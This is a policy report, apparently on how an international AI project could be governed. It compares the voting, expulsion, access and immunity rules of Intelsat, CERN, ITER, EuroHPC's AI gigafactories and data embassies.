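Rockets gave the United States its strongest leverage. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338*, Bundy (1965) recorded President Johnson's approval of a policy on helping other countries develop communications satellites. The policy's text, *NSAM 338-R* (1965), tied this help to the single global system set up by the 1964 treaty and applied the same limits to launches. A member that disliked a vote therefore could not easily leave and launch its own satellite. France and Germany launched a regional satellite in 1974 on an American rocket, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979.

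### The renegotiation

The interim treaty called for a permanent one to take effect by 1 January 1970. The conference to negotiate it opened in Washington in February 1969. Delegates met in three full sessions, with committee work in between, and agreed on a text in May 1971. The permanent treaty came into force on 12 February 1973, four years after the talks began and three years late. The interim treaty had taken six months from the Rome meeting to signature.

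Abbott Washburn, who took part on the American side, told the COMSAT History Project that the main question was how far the United States would let the organisation become international. Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States", he said, and most of its members wanted that to end. Japan and Australia, which the Americans had once brought in to balance Europe, proposed the compromise that became the basis of the final draft.

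Delay suited the United States, because the interim rules stayed in force until a new treaty replaced them. Service continued, and the country kept its majority for three extra years. Forethought reports that American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. They could also veto the new treaty, because it needed approval from two thirds of the members holding two thirds of the old quotas, and the United States held more than half of those quotas. It used the veto to bargain, and eventually accepted a treaty that reduced its power.

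Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), each member's investment was based on its use of the satellites. Votes on the new Board of Governors were based on most of that use, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them. Any excess was split equally among the other governors, which helped the smallest most. Under the text in the United Nations treaty series (United Nations, 1981), a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however many votes they held.

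The second route ended the American veto. With 40% of the votes, the United States could keep the others from reaching two thirds, but they could now act anyway unless at least three other governors sided with it. To pass a decision, it needed about 26.7 votes from at least three other governors. It had previously needed 12.5 votes. A paper before the Belgian Chamber of Representatives listed the end of the veto among the treaty's main changes.

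| | 1964: the fourteen listed matters | 1964: after 60 days, where that applied | 1973: substantive matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the US needed to pass a decision | 12.5 votes from others | 8.5 votes from others | 26.7 votes from at least three others |
| Whether the rest could act without the US | No | No | Yes, if at most two governors joined it in refusing |
| Who could block without the US | Members with more than 26.5 votes | Members with more than 30.5 votes | Four or more governors with over a third of the votes |

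The figures for 1964 use the founders' original quotas, and those for 1973 assume that the United States was at its 40% limit.

COMSAT's management was to end in early 1979, six years after the treaty took effect, and an international staff under a director general took over. Members also gained a way to set up separate systems for international calls. They had to consult Intelsat first about technical compatibility and the economic harm such a system might cause, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, attributes this loosening to the technology's success, arguing that a single agency could no longer accommodate all the political interests involved as the technology's full potential became known.

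The new treaty made members less secure in one respect, because it allowed expulsion for breaking any obligation, not just for failing to pay. That power belonged to the assemblies, where each member had one vote and two thirds had to agree, so size gave the United States no advantage. The treaty also allowed countries outside Intelsat to use the satellites at the same rates as members, so an expelled member would not necessarily lose the service.

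### How fast they built it, and how often they agreed

*Live via Satellite*, a history, dates the launch of Early Bird, the first Intelsat satellite, to 6 April 1965, less than eight months after the treaty was signed. Commercial telephone service across the Atlantic started on 28 June. This speed is weak evidence about the voting rule, because COMSAT had ordered the satellite before the treaty was signed. The time Intelsat took to reach global coverage is better evidence. It did so in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Five years from signature is quick for an international organisation, though the treaty had aimed for late 1967. It is unclear whether disagreements in the committee contributed to the delay.

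Forethought's report says that most decisions under the interim rules were unanimous, and its later note says that the committee took most of them without a vote. Neither gives a count, and both seem to rely on one history of satellite communications. Even if they are right, agreement without a vote does not show that the allies were content. A government that expected to lose in 60 days had little reason to risk goodwill on a formal objection. The Americans also had a reason to settle early, since a united Europe could delay a contract by two months. So the rule may have shaped decisions that never came to a vote.

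### How far the comparison with AI holds

Free access to technical information was one of the main things European governments gained from Intelsat, and it is the hardest term to carry over to AI, because satellites involved no secret comparable to a model's weights. A member with every drawing of an Intelsat satellite still needed a rocket to use the design, and the treaty kept rocket technology out of the exchange, whereas someone who copies a model's weights needs only chips to run them. Forethought suggests limiting membership to close allies, or giving full technical access only to a few founders. A proposed AGI treaty modelled on Intelsat adds separate protection for the weights.

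Owning the ground stations gave Intelsat members some protection against disconnection, although the stations could not provide service without the satellites, just as a data centre cannot provide AI services without a model. If the United States had cut France off, Americans would also have lost their satellite calls to France, and COMSAT would have lost its share of the revenue. By contrast, an AI company can serve a French hospital over the internet without relying on any French equipment. If it cuts the hospital off, it loses a customer, but American users are unaffected, at least when the company can distinguish them from the hospital.

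Military use was also easier to separate from civilian use with satellites than it would be with AI. In early 1964 the Pentagon hoped to use half the capacity of COMSAT's satellites. The European governments called the idea a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join such a system. The armed forces eventually launched their own satellites. A general-purpose AI model can write a sales letter or help to plan an attack, so a consortium could not keep the military out simply by building a second system. Forethought concedes that the military importance of AGI would make a joint project harder, but thinks one with limited membership is still feasible.

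In other ways today's allies are better placed. American satellites in 1964 didn't depend on anything from Europe, while American AI depends on chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. Forethought expects this to win allies better terms but slow the talks down, because governments with something to withhold can wait.

The 1964 bargain also depended on all parties expecting the American lead to shrink. The Europeans could accept a weak position for a few years in exchange for a promise to renegotiate, and the United States was giving up control that it expected to lose anyway. Forethought acknowledges that an American government that expects its lead in AI to grow may be less willing to make that promise. Its allies would also have less reason to wait, since they would negotiate the permanent treaty from a weaker position than they had for the interim one.

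## CERN and ITER after 2022: when partners want a participant out

Intelsat's 1964 treaty let members expel a state only for failing to pay. Two scientific bodies faced a harder case after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, because many of Russia's partners wanted it out even though it was doing its share of the work. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory in Geneva, ended its cooperation with Russian institutions in November 2024. Russia is still a full member of ITER, a project in southern France to build an experimental reactor and show that nuclear fusion can supply power.

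### A partner at CERN, a member at ITER

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each of CERN's member states one vote in the organisation's governing Council. Routine matters need a simple majority of those voting. Larger matters, including cooperation with outside bodies, need two thirds of all member states. CERN had 23 members in 2022, so 16 had to agree and eight could block. Abstaining or staying away had the same effect as voting against.

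Russia was an observer at the CERN Council, not one of the 23 member states, and had no vote. Its institutes took part under a 2019 cooperation agreement that ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' written notice. Their role was still substantial. CERN's *Russian Federation* lists Russian work on all four large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the laboratory's main accelerator, and a group of Russian computing centres that supported them.

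ITER's seven members are Euratom (the EU's atomic energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. All seven signed its founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). ITER's Council tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. Votes reflect contributions, which gives Europe 45.6% and the other members 9.1% each, according to Forethought. Europe would need only one partner for a bare majority, but the Council's internal rules of procedure set the actual threshold, and Forethought could not find them.

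The biggest decisions require unanimity, so the voting weights make no difference to them. This applies to 12 of the 26 Council powers listed in the ITER agreement, including appointing the director-general, setting the total budget, changing how members share the cost, admitting a new member, working with outsiders and waiving the organisation's legal immunity. Russia, like every other member, can veto any of these. Science|Business reported that when Britain looked for a way to stay partly involved in ITER after leaving the EU's nuclear research programme, it needed the agreement of the founding members, including Russia.

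### How CERN ended the cooperation

At an extraordinary session twelve days after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions. The resolution required a two-thirds majority of all member states (CERN, 2022), and the same majority applied at the Council's June session. Neither session's text gives the number of states that voted in favour.

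On 25 March the Council approved wider restrictions that CERN's managers had already imposed, stopping exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and with Belarus, which had helped the invasion. The Council also barred new researchers from institutions in both countries from joining the laboratory. In June it adopted CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), a resolution that recounts these steps and states an intention to end the Russian agreement when its term ran out. The Council kept the option to reconsider if the war took a different course. It made the final decision in December 2023, and CERN (2023) announced that cooperation would end on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and on 30 November 2024 for Russia.

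CERN could end its agreement with Russia by giving notice, without showing that Russia had broken it. The agreement required six months' notice, and CERN gave almost a year. Russia remained a contractual partner for 33 months after the invasion. The notice period protected Russian institutes from an abrupt end to the agreement, but it did not stop the March 2022 freeze from ending much of what the agreement provided within five weeks of the invasion.

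Researchers already at CERN had more time because the freeze applied only to new arrivals. In spring 2023 the experiments decided to leave Russian institutes out of the author lists on their publications, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). CERN ended relations with Russian institutions when the agreement expired, but Russian scientists employed elsewhere could continue their work. The only available indication of how many had to leave is a reposted news headline, *CERN cuts ties with Russia, will expel hundreds of scientists by December*.

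CERN thus decided access by employer, while the American order of June 2026 decided it by nationality and so cut off Anthropic's own foreign engineers. A person's employer is much easier to check than their passport, and a scientist who objects to the war can change employers.

It is less clear what happened to Russian-built equipment, because CERN's announcement covers dates and people but not property. Materials had stopped moving in both directions in March 2022, so the hardware probably stayed where it was, regardless of who had paid for it.

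The Council made one exception, for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow. In March 2022 it had suspended the institute's observer status and ruled out new joint work (European Physical Society, *CERN Council takes further measures in response to the invasion of Ukraine*), but it did not end the relationship. In July 2026 the institute's director toured the ITER site in the delegation of Russia's science minister, so the institute is not sharply separate from the Russian state.

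### Why Russia stayed in ITER

Three weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Jan Panek, the European Commission official responsible for ITER, told members of the European Parliament that the ITER agreement contained no provision for excluding a signatory. Science|Business' *Russian participation in ITER nuclear fusion project ‘not an easy subject’* (2022) reports that he thought some form of sanction was technically possible, but that the seven members would struggle to agree on one. China and India, both members, had not condemned the invasion. In 2025, the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, also told Parliament that the agreement had no provision for exclusion, according to the KSE Institute's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* (2025).

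The other six ITER members cannot add an expulsion clause on their own, because an amendment needs a unanimous recommendation from the Council and then ratification by every party. Russia could refuse at either stage. Ending the treaty early also requires all seven members to agree.

States have escaped this kind of problem before. As Forethought describes in its note on voting rules, when some members of GATT, the post-war trade agreement, resisted new commitments in the 1990s, the largest traders withdrew and founded the World Trade Organization. The rest had to follow or lose their trading rights with them. ITER's founders made it nearly impossible to do the same. Once the treaty has been in force for ten years, any member may give notice to withdraw except Euratom, the European member that hosts the reactor, and a member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction. Europe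 therefore can't leave and start again without Russia.

Russia's partners also needed its parts. ITER's members contribute components as well as cash, each through its own domestic agency. Russia was a major supplier of the superconducting material for the magnets and was making eight of the devices that heat the fuel, a third of the total. It also built one of the large ring-shaped magnets. The Council can transfer responsibility for a component from one member to another only if the members concerned consent, so the others could not reassign Russia's share without its agreement. They could have built duplicates at their own expense, but the largest pieces would have taken years.

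Alice Teodorescu Måwe, a Swedish member of the European Parliament, called Russia's membership of ITER deeply problematic in May 2025. But in *Russia’s involvement in ITER* (Teodorescu Måwe, 2025) she accepted that no party could be excluded in practice without endangering the whole project. Better drafting could have filled the gap Panek had described in the treaty, but an expulsion clause would not have replaced the parts that Russia was making.

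European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) summarises a harsher view from Olena Lapenko of the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, that ITER has in effect become an exception to the sanctions and that Russia has strengthened its role as a supplier during the war. Recent events partly support this. In June 2026 ITER signed a scientific and technical cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian nuclear research centre, according to ITER (2026), and the minister's visit followed a month later. CERN's Council, by contrast, had ruled out new collaborations of this kind within two weeks of the invasion.

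CERN and ITER are an imperfect comparison because Russia was a partner at CERN but a founder of ITER, CERN's accelerator was already running while ITER's reactor was half built, and CERN's members were mostly European. CERN also might not have been able to remove Russia if it had been a full member. Two thirds of the members can end the membership of a state that "fails to fulfil its obligations under this Convention", but those obligations concern things like paying contributions, and invading a neighbour does not obviously breach any of them. In its 2022 resolutions the Council appealed to the organisation's values, which was enough to let a contract lapse but might not have been enough to expel a member. An expelled member could also have taken the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

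### What has slowed ITER down

In March 2022 ITER's official goal was to switch the machine on in December 2025. A revised schedule, Baseline 2024, puts the first fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in 2035, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The delay is shorter than the ten years between those dates, because switching the machine on is an easier milestone than fusing deuterium, but it is still long for a project that began construction in 2010.

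In October 2025 the EU's auditors warned that Europe's contribution to ITER had grown by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, as Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives €22 billion for the entire project. The two figures must be calculated differently, because Europe's share can't exceed the total. Members that contribute components build them at their own prices, so no single bill covers the whole project.

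Most of the documented causes are technical. Panek blamed pandemic supply problems and the uncertainty of building something for the first time. By 2024 the project was also repairing key components. The European Parliament's budgetary control committee also saw poor management as a cause, and in April 2016 it unanimously refused to recommend signing off the EU's spending on ITER. EU Reporter's *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project* (2016) lists cost overruns, delays and mismanagement among the committee's complaints. The founding treaty requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor every two years to review the project's management. The assessor has full access to staff and records, but the Council decides the scope of the review, and the assessor reports only to the Council.

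The war also delayed a Russian magnet nine metres wide that was due to leave St Petersburg in May 2022. Sanctions kept Russian ships out of European ports, and the magnet sailed only in November, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. ITER was technically exempt from the sanctions, according to Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war*, but it still needed a ship that could make the delivery. The six-month delay was partly an engineering problem and partly an institutional one. The members had divided up the work so that each would make something, which left the project waiting for one factory in one country. It is unclear whether the late magnet delayed the reactor as a whole.

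There is little evidence that vetoes themselves cause delays. The Council received the proposed new baseline in June 2024 and asked for more study of its cost and timing. In November, ITER (2024) announced support only for the "overall approach". At the same meeting, the Council approved a 2025 budget that followed the new plan, so work continued while the members were still deciding. This was possible because the treaty requires unanimity for the total budget but not for each year's budget within it.

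The project has also sped up without any change to its voting rules. ITER (2025) reported that it had been somewhat ahead of schedule and under budget in both 2024 and 2025. In November 2026 engineers installed the seventh of the nine sections that form the reactor chamber, about six months early. The same seven members held the same vetoes throughout, so unanimity alone cannot explain the earlier delays. The recent progress looks a little better than it is, because it is measured against a schedule that managers drew up after the worst slippage.

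A unanimity rule can still do harm. ITER's members agreed on the design before they signed the treaty, so their Council mostly supervises work that everyone has already accepted. A body that trains AI models would have to choose new goals every year or so, and any member could veto each choice.

### What a "CERN for AI" would have to add

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want several countries to fund one public laboratory for advanced AI, as European states did for particle physics. The slogan specifies shared funding and a common site but gives little detail on how partners would separate. CERN's legal terms fill only some of the gaps, and ITER's fill others.

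| | Full member of CERN | Russia as CERN's partner | Member of ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removal | Breach of the Convention | None needed at the end of a term | The treaty has none |
| Who must agree | Two thirds of all members | Two thirds of all members | All seven, including the target |
| Notice of removal | None specified | Six months | Does not arise |
| Leaving by choice | Takes effect at the end of the next financial year | Six months' notice before the term ends | Possible after ten years, except for the host |

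The grounds for removing a member need the most work. Members of a shared AI laboratory might want to remove a partner for starting a war, copying model weights, using a model in a cyberattack or allowing a theft. A general clause about unmet obligations covers these only if the treaty obliges members to avoid them. Someone would also have to establish the facts, and a secret copy is harder to prove than an unpaid bill.

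CERN's rule of one state, one vote was controversial from the start, and outside observers pushed for weighted votes instead. Forethought tentatively considers weighted voting acceptable to Western allies in a joint AI project, since Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 3% and 1% of the votes. But both had little money at stake compared with what a frontier AI project would cost, and the bank cannot shut down a member's hospitals, as disconnection from shared AI infrastructure could.

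Notice requirements have to cover suspension as well as removal. CERN's Convention suspends a member's vote when it falls about two years behind on payments, but contains no procedure for suspending its use of the machines. Russia's experience suggests that the harm comes from losing access. A consortium could promise a member a year's notice before expulsion and still stop its computing jobs the same day, unless the treaty also guarantees a minimum service during a dispute.

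The return of assets is harder for AI than for physics. CERN's Convention gives a departing member no refund, and if the organisation dissolves, only the remaining members share what is left. ITER's treaty lets a departing member keep the rights it has already acquired. These include the irrevocable, free licences that members must grant one another to use the project's inventions in publicly funded fusion research. Applied to AI, the same wording would let an expelled state keep running any model whose weights it already held. Most of this problem therefore depends on who holds the weights, a choice that Abecassis and colleagues leave to the founders of their proposed partnership.

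CERN's Convention also requires the laboratory to publish its results and to stay out of military work. An AI laboratory that copied these rules might have to release its model weights to everyone, and expelling a member would then not keep the models from it. If the founders dropped the publication rule, they would lose one of the features that made CERN easy for its members to trust.

*Immunity* stops national courts from hearing cases against an international organisation or seizing its property without its consent. A data embassy gives similar protection to one state's servers abroad. CERN's Convention leaves the details to separate agreements with each member. ITER's treaty grants the organisation the immunity it needs for its work, and this applies in every member's territory. The Council can waive it only by unanimous vote. If an AI laboratory had the same immunity as ITER, a court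 in the host state could not order it to hand over its model weights unless every member agreed.

The host keeps some control over the site despite ITER's immunity. ITER must obey French law on nuclear safety, licensing and the environment, and France's nuclear regulator has significant influence over its schedule. In June 2026 ITER's Council welcomed the regulator's agreement to exempt the reactor chamber from rules on pressure equipment, which ITER (2026) expected to save time and money. Decisions on these matters also need Europe's consent in the Council. An AI laboratory on similar terms would be immune from the host's courts but still subject to its safety inspectors, who could demand changes or refuse a licence.

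The members' export laws leave another gap. Under ITER's treaty, a member need not hand over material or technology that its export controls forbid it to transfer. If an AI treaty contained the same clause, the United States could stop deliveries of American chips without a vote and without breaching the treaty. The organisation's immunity also would not automatically cover a private company it hired to run the data centre. That company's home government could write to it directly, as Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

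## EuroHPC and the AI gigafactories: votes and machine time in proportion to money

CERN gives every member state one vote, and ITER gives each member a veto over the largest decisions. By contrast, when the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU, or EuroHPC) buys a supercomputer, only the EU and the states that help pay for it vote on the purchase. The more a state pays, the more votes and computing time it gets.

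### Members and machines

EuroHPC is an EU body in Luxembourg through which the EU, national governments and industry buy and run supercomputers together. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* and its annexed statutes set out its rules. The EU, represented by the European Commission, is a member, as are all 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway. The statutes also admit a few other countries, such as Switzerland and Turkey, if they are associated with an EU funding programme. Two industry associations are private members. Under the regulation, they and their member companies are expected to contribute at least €900 million but have no vote.

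The EU pays up to half of the purchase and running costs of a "high-end" machine, one of the most powerful of its time, and EuroHPC owns it. For a mid-range machine, the EU pays at most 35% and shares ownership. A host organisation in an EU country operates each machine, and that country pays the remaining costs, alone or with partner states.

A 2024 amendment added AI factories. The Council of the EU describes an AI factory as an AI supercomputer with a data centre and support services. According to EU Monitor, an existing host can apply to become an AI factory if its machine can train large general-purpose models. EuroHPC JU counts 19 AI factories in 16 countries in its slides.

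The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) then added AI gigafactories. The Council expects the next generation of frontier models to need sites with at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful AI factories. Private consortia are to build and run these sites, with public money covering less than half the cost.

### Four ways of counting votes

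EuroHPC's Governing Board tries for consensus and votes only if that fails. The EU always has half the votes and cannot split them, so nothing passes without the Commission. The states share the other half in proportions that depend on the decision.

| Decision | How the states divide their half | What is needed besides the EU's vote | Which states can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, administrative budget, rules for using the EU's computing time | Equally | Half of the states' votes | More than half of the states |
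| Choice of a host site or a gigafactory consortium | EU countries only | 55% of EU countries, with 65% of their population | 13 of the 27, or countries with over 35% of the population |
| Tender, purchase or sale of one supercomputer | By contribution to that machine | Enough for 75% of all votes | States paying more than half of the states' contribution |
| Research grants, training and networks | Equally, then as for a host site | 55% of the states' votes, then the population majority | More than 45% of the states, or those that could block a host site |

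Absent members count in the total, so, as at CERN, not attending has the same effect as voting against. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, and with one mid-sized ally they could block the choice of a host site.

### Who can block the purchase of a machine

JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, is one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Suppose the EU and Germany each pay half of its cost. Each then has 50 of the 100 votes. Launching the tender, accepting a bid or later selling the machine takes 75 votes, so either can block these decisions. France has no vote because it paid nothing towards the machine.

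When several states pay, some of them may have no veto. Suppose A pays 50% of the states' contribution, B 30% and C 20%, which gives them 25, 15 and 10 votes. The EU can reach the 75 votes needed with A alone or with B and C, so neither A nor B and C together can block a decision. If A pays 51%, it has 25.5 votes and a veto, because the others have only 74.5.

The EU itself has half the votes whether it pays 50% of the cost, 35% or, for a gigafactory, 17%. In Intelsat's early years, by contrast, the American quota set both how much the United States paid and how many votes it had.

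Limiting the vote to states that pay means that few parties can block a purchase. If a machine has one host country, only two parties can do so, even though EuroHPC has about thirty members. Choosing the site is harder, because every EU country votes on it.

### How members divide the computing time

The EU's share of a machine's time matches its share of the cost, up to half for a high-end machine and 35% for a mid-range one. The host country gets the rest, or divides it with its partners by agreement. Under the assumptions above, half of JUPITER's time goes into an EU pool and half to Germany.

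The Governing Board sets the rules for the EU pool, and states vote on those rules whether or not they helped pay for the machine. Researchers apply for time through open calls, and reviewers assess their proposals. This time is free for public bodies, for research under the EU's main programmes and, where appropriate, for small companies' own innovation. The regulation gives other states no claim on Germany's half.

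Users qualify if they live, work or have their business in an EU country or in a non-EU country associated with the relevant EU programmes. A Canadian engineer working in Munich therefore qualifies, whereas the American order of June 2026 cut off Canadian engineers working in San Francisco.

Commercial users pay market prices, and their fees go towards EuroHPC's running costs. They can have at most 20% of the EU pool, which would be 10% of JUPITER's total time. This limit does not apply to the host country's share.

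If the EU asks, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access, outside the usual calls, for health or climate emergencies, crisis management, or cases that the EU considers essential to its security and defence. The board sets the conditions in advance but does not vote on each request. This rule appears in an article about the EU's share of machine time, which suggests that Germany's half is exempt, but the wording covers "the EuroHPC supercomputers" without that limit. It is also unclear whose jobs would have to wait.

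The 2021 regulation said that use of the machines should focus on civilian applications. The Council of the EU removed that phrase in 2026, so the rules no longer separate civilian from military use as clearly as CERN's do.

### Refusing and removing participants

A state that stops paying gets a written warning and a deadline from the executive director. If it misses the deadline, the Governing Board decides whether to end its membership or take some other measure, and the state has no vote until it has paid. The board can also remove any member that fails to meet its obligations. Removal requires the support of the Commission and half of the states, a lower threshold than the two thirds that CERN requires.

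As at CERN, invading a neighbour would not obviously breach a member's obligations. The statutes allow removal on security grounds only for private members, and only when a change in their composition worries the Commission. The board cannot remove the EU, because no decision passes without the EU's vote. If the EU left, EuroHPC would have to dissolve. If the other members fall behind on their payments, the Commission can cut or suspend the EU's without a board vote.

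An EU country expelled from EuroHPC would lose its vote, but its researchers could still apply for machine time from the EU pool. The pool is open to users in every EU country, and the regulation does not make this depend on the country's membership of EuroHPC.

Non-EU countries are more exposed because their users qualify through association agreements with the EU, which EuroHPC's board does not control. If Switzerland's association lapsed, its researchers would lose their general right to apply, and the board could readmit them only as a justified exception. A member leaving EuroHPC must give six months' notice and meet any commitments made before then.

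The board may also exclude suppliers from a purchase for reasons of security or strategic autonomy. For gigafactories, the 2026 rules also require the company that represents a consortium to have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by people or companies established there. Other partners can come from outside the EU, unless their participation would harm the EU's interests or security. A foreign government can sign a cooperation agreement with the EU that in principle exempts its companies from these restrictions.

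### A private machine with public vetoes

The EU pays for up to 17% of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match that. The consortium pays the rest and all the running costs. If the equipment costs €3 billion, the EU can contribute €510 million in return for 17% of the computing time. If the states contribute the same, the consortium can sell the remaining 66%.

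A state with a smaller budget gets less computing time. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time and that EuroHPC would match this amount. At a site with €3 billion of equipment, Portugal and EuroHPC would each get roughly 7% of the time.

The regulation let the EU and the states either help pay for construction or commit in advance to buying computing time. The official tender uses advance purchase, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an analysis by the digital-policy group Open Future. The consortium must therefore finance construction itself, and the public pays once the machine works. That shields taxpayers if the project fails early, but it leaves EuroHPC as a customer with a contract of at least five years, whereas the other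 option would have made it a part-owner of the machine.

The public side also has some vetoes over the consortium. Each gigafactory must have a governance body made up of the Commission and the states that are paying. The consortium needs this body's approval before it signs access agreements with foreign customers that might threaten the EU's interests, changes who ultimately controls the site (for example, through a sale to a foreign owner), moves critical assets out of the EU, or significantly changes the site's purpose. The consortium otherwise runs the business, and the public body would have no general say over which models customers train.

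EuroHPC's own board again needs 75% of the votes to decide matters concerning this body, with the states' half divided by contribution. If one state provides all the national money, that state and the EU can each block a decision. The private partners may pay for two thirds of the equipment, but they have no vote on EuroHPC's board.

### Who owns the weights, and who can read them

Neither regulation settles who owns a model a user trains on these machines. EuroHPC owns the assets it generates itself, and a university's model is not obviously one of them. The user presumably owns the model unless a contract provides otherwise.

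Others may still have a right to some of the results. Apart from small companies working on their own innovation, users of EuroHPC supercomputers must take an "open science approach" to sharing the knowledge they gain. It is unclear whether this requires them to publish model weights. If EuroHPC funds the research with a grant, EU institutions and member governments can also obtain results that they need for policy, but only for non-commercial use and under confidentiality rules. A government could therefore ask for a model's weights if they count as results.

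The rule for open frontier models is clearer. Under the 2026 regulation, the EU can give free computing time to European projects that develop them. EuroHPC chooses the projects through an EU-wide competition, and the models must be widely available to Europe's public authorities, scientists and businesses.

The main protection for models that their owners want to keep secret is legal. The host organisation must protect trade secrets and other confidential data, and the Court of Justice of the EU hears disputes over the hosting agreement. EuroHPC and its staff have the EU's legal immunities, but the host organisation does not gain them by running the machine, so national courts and police still have authority over the host's administrators.

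Those administrators could copy an unencrypted model from disk or memory, and the regulations do not require technology that would prevent this, such as processors that hide the weights from administrators. Machines designed for industrial users must meet stricter confidentiality standards, but the regulation does not specify the details.

### What foreign suppliers could withhold

Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the gigafactories will depend on American chips. A Commission press release, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, announced letters of intent with the American chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give consortia "seamless access" to hardware. A letter of intent is much weaker than an access right, and the American government could still refuse an export licence. According to Creatives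 Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories*, the tender does not require consortia to move to European-designed processors later.

If deliveries stopped, the installed chips would keep working, but the consortium would lose new chips, replacement parts and probably software updates. American law can also restrict whom a gigafactory serves. The US rule of November 2026 on computing power for Chinese companies would apply to a site with advanced American chips even if the European governance body had approved the customer.

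KI Bundesverband (2026), Germany's AI industry association, asked EuroHPC to reject consortia dominated by large non-European cloud companies. The ownership test partly meets this request. But the tender lets these companies rent much of the capacity as "anchor customers", whose steady payments help finance a site. Open Future quotes a clause under which their services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". A European hospital using an American cloud service inside a gigafactory could therefore still lose that service because of a US government order.

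Large customers also have economic leverage. A consortium that relied on one American company for half of its income would struggle if that company left, regardless of who held the votes on EuroHPC's board. The tender requires bidders with only a few big customers to present a plan, with deadlines, for attracting others.

### The gigafactory programme in late 2026

EuroHPC's existing machines took years to build. It chose Jülich as the site for JUPITER in June 2022, after a call for host sites, and Germany inaugurated the machine more than three years later, in September 2025.

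ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that an informal call for AI gigafactories in 2025 drew 77 proposals. In slides from that year, EuroHPC JU planned to open the official call in the fourth quarter. It opened on 30 July 2026, about seven months after that quarter ended.

The Commission sent the Council its proposal for the new law on 15 July 2025 (Council of the EU, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC*, 2025). Six months later the governments adopted it unanimously in a two-day written vote, so the vote was not the main obstacle. The call opened another six months after that. In between, the states had to commit their money and agree on a joint purchase, because the regulation requires both before a call. Agence Europe lists 18 EU countries that signed the purchasing agreement, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain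 but not the Netherlands.

Much of the money is still uncertain. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) gives the public offer as €10 billion. According to Open Future's breakdown, the EU has committed €1 billion now, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. The states would at least match both amounts. If the EU pays its maximum share of 17% of the computing equipment, €1 billion supports about €5.9 billion of equipment. The full €5 billion would support about €29 billion, close to the €30 billion the Commission hopes will be invested in up to seven sites.

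Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline for bids was moved in October from 12 November to 3 December because none had arrived. Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence that they had lost interest. After a further notice on 5 November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) listed deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027.

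The Commission wants the gigafactories running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). A consortium that bids in February would have about 17 months to win the contract, raise the money, obtain the chips and open the site. The regulation allows existing AI factories to expand into gigafactories, and these would have a better chance of meeting that date than a consortium starting with an empty site.

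## Data embassies: servers outside the host state's legal reach

In a data embassy, one state keeps its servers in a data centre on another's territory, and the host promises that its officials will not enter the room, seize the machines or demand the files. This is meant to remove the authority that the host's courts and police would otherwise have. By contrast, when EuroHPC places a supercomputer in Germany, German courts and police keep their authority over the organisation that runs it. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first data embassy treaty in June 2017, for government records. Since 2025, governments and companies have proposed similar arrangements for AI.

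### Why Estonia wanted a copy abroad

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) traces the idea of data embassies to large cyberattacks in 2007, which showed Estonia how much it depended on digital services. According to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*, the state also had to be able to function through a huge cyberattack or an invasion, which could only come from Russia. If Estonia lost its servers at home, officials could run essential services from a copy abroad.

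Estonia chose ten priority databases to copy. GovInsider lists the treasury's information system, the pension and business registers, and the database of identity documents among them. A government in exile would struggle to reconstruct these. The copying was still unfinished in June 2019, two years after the signing, when Euronews (2019) reported that six more transfers were due by September.

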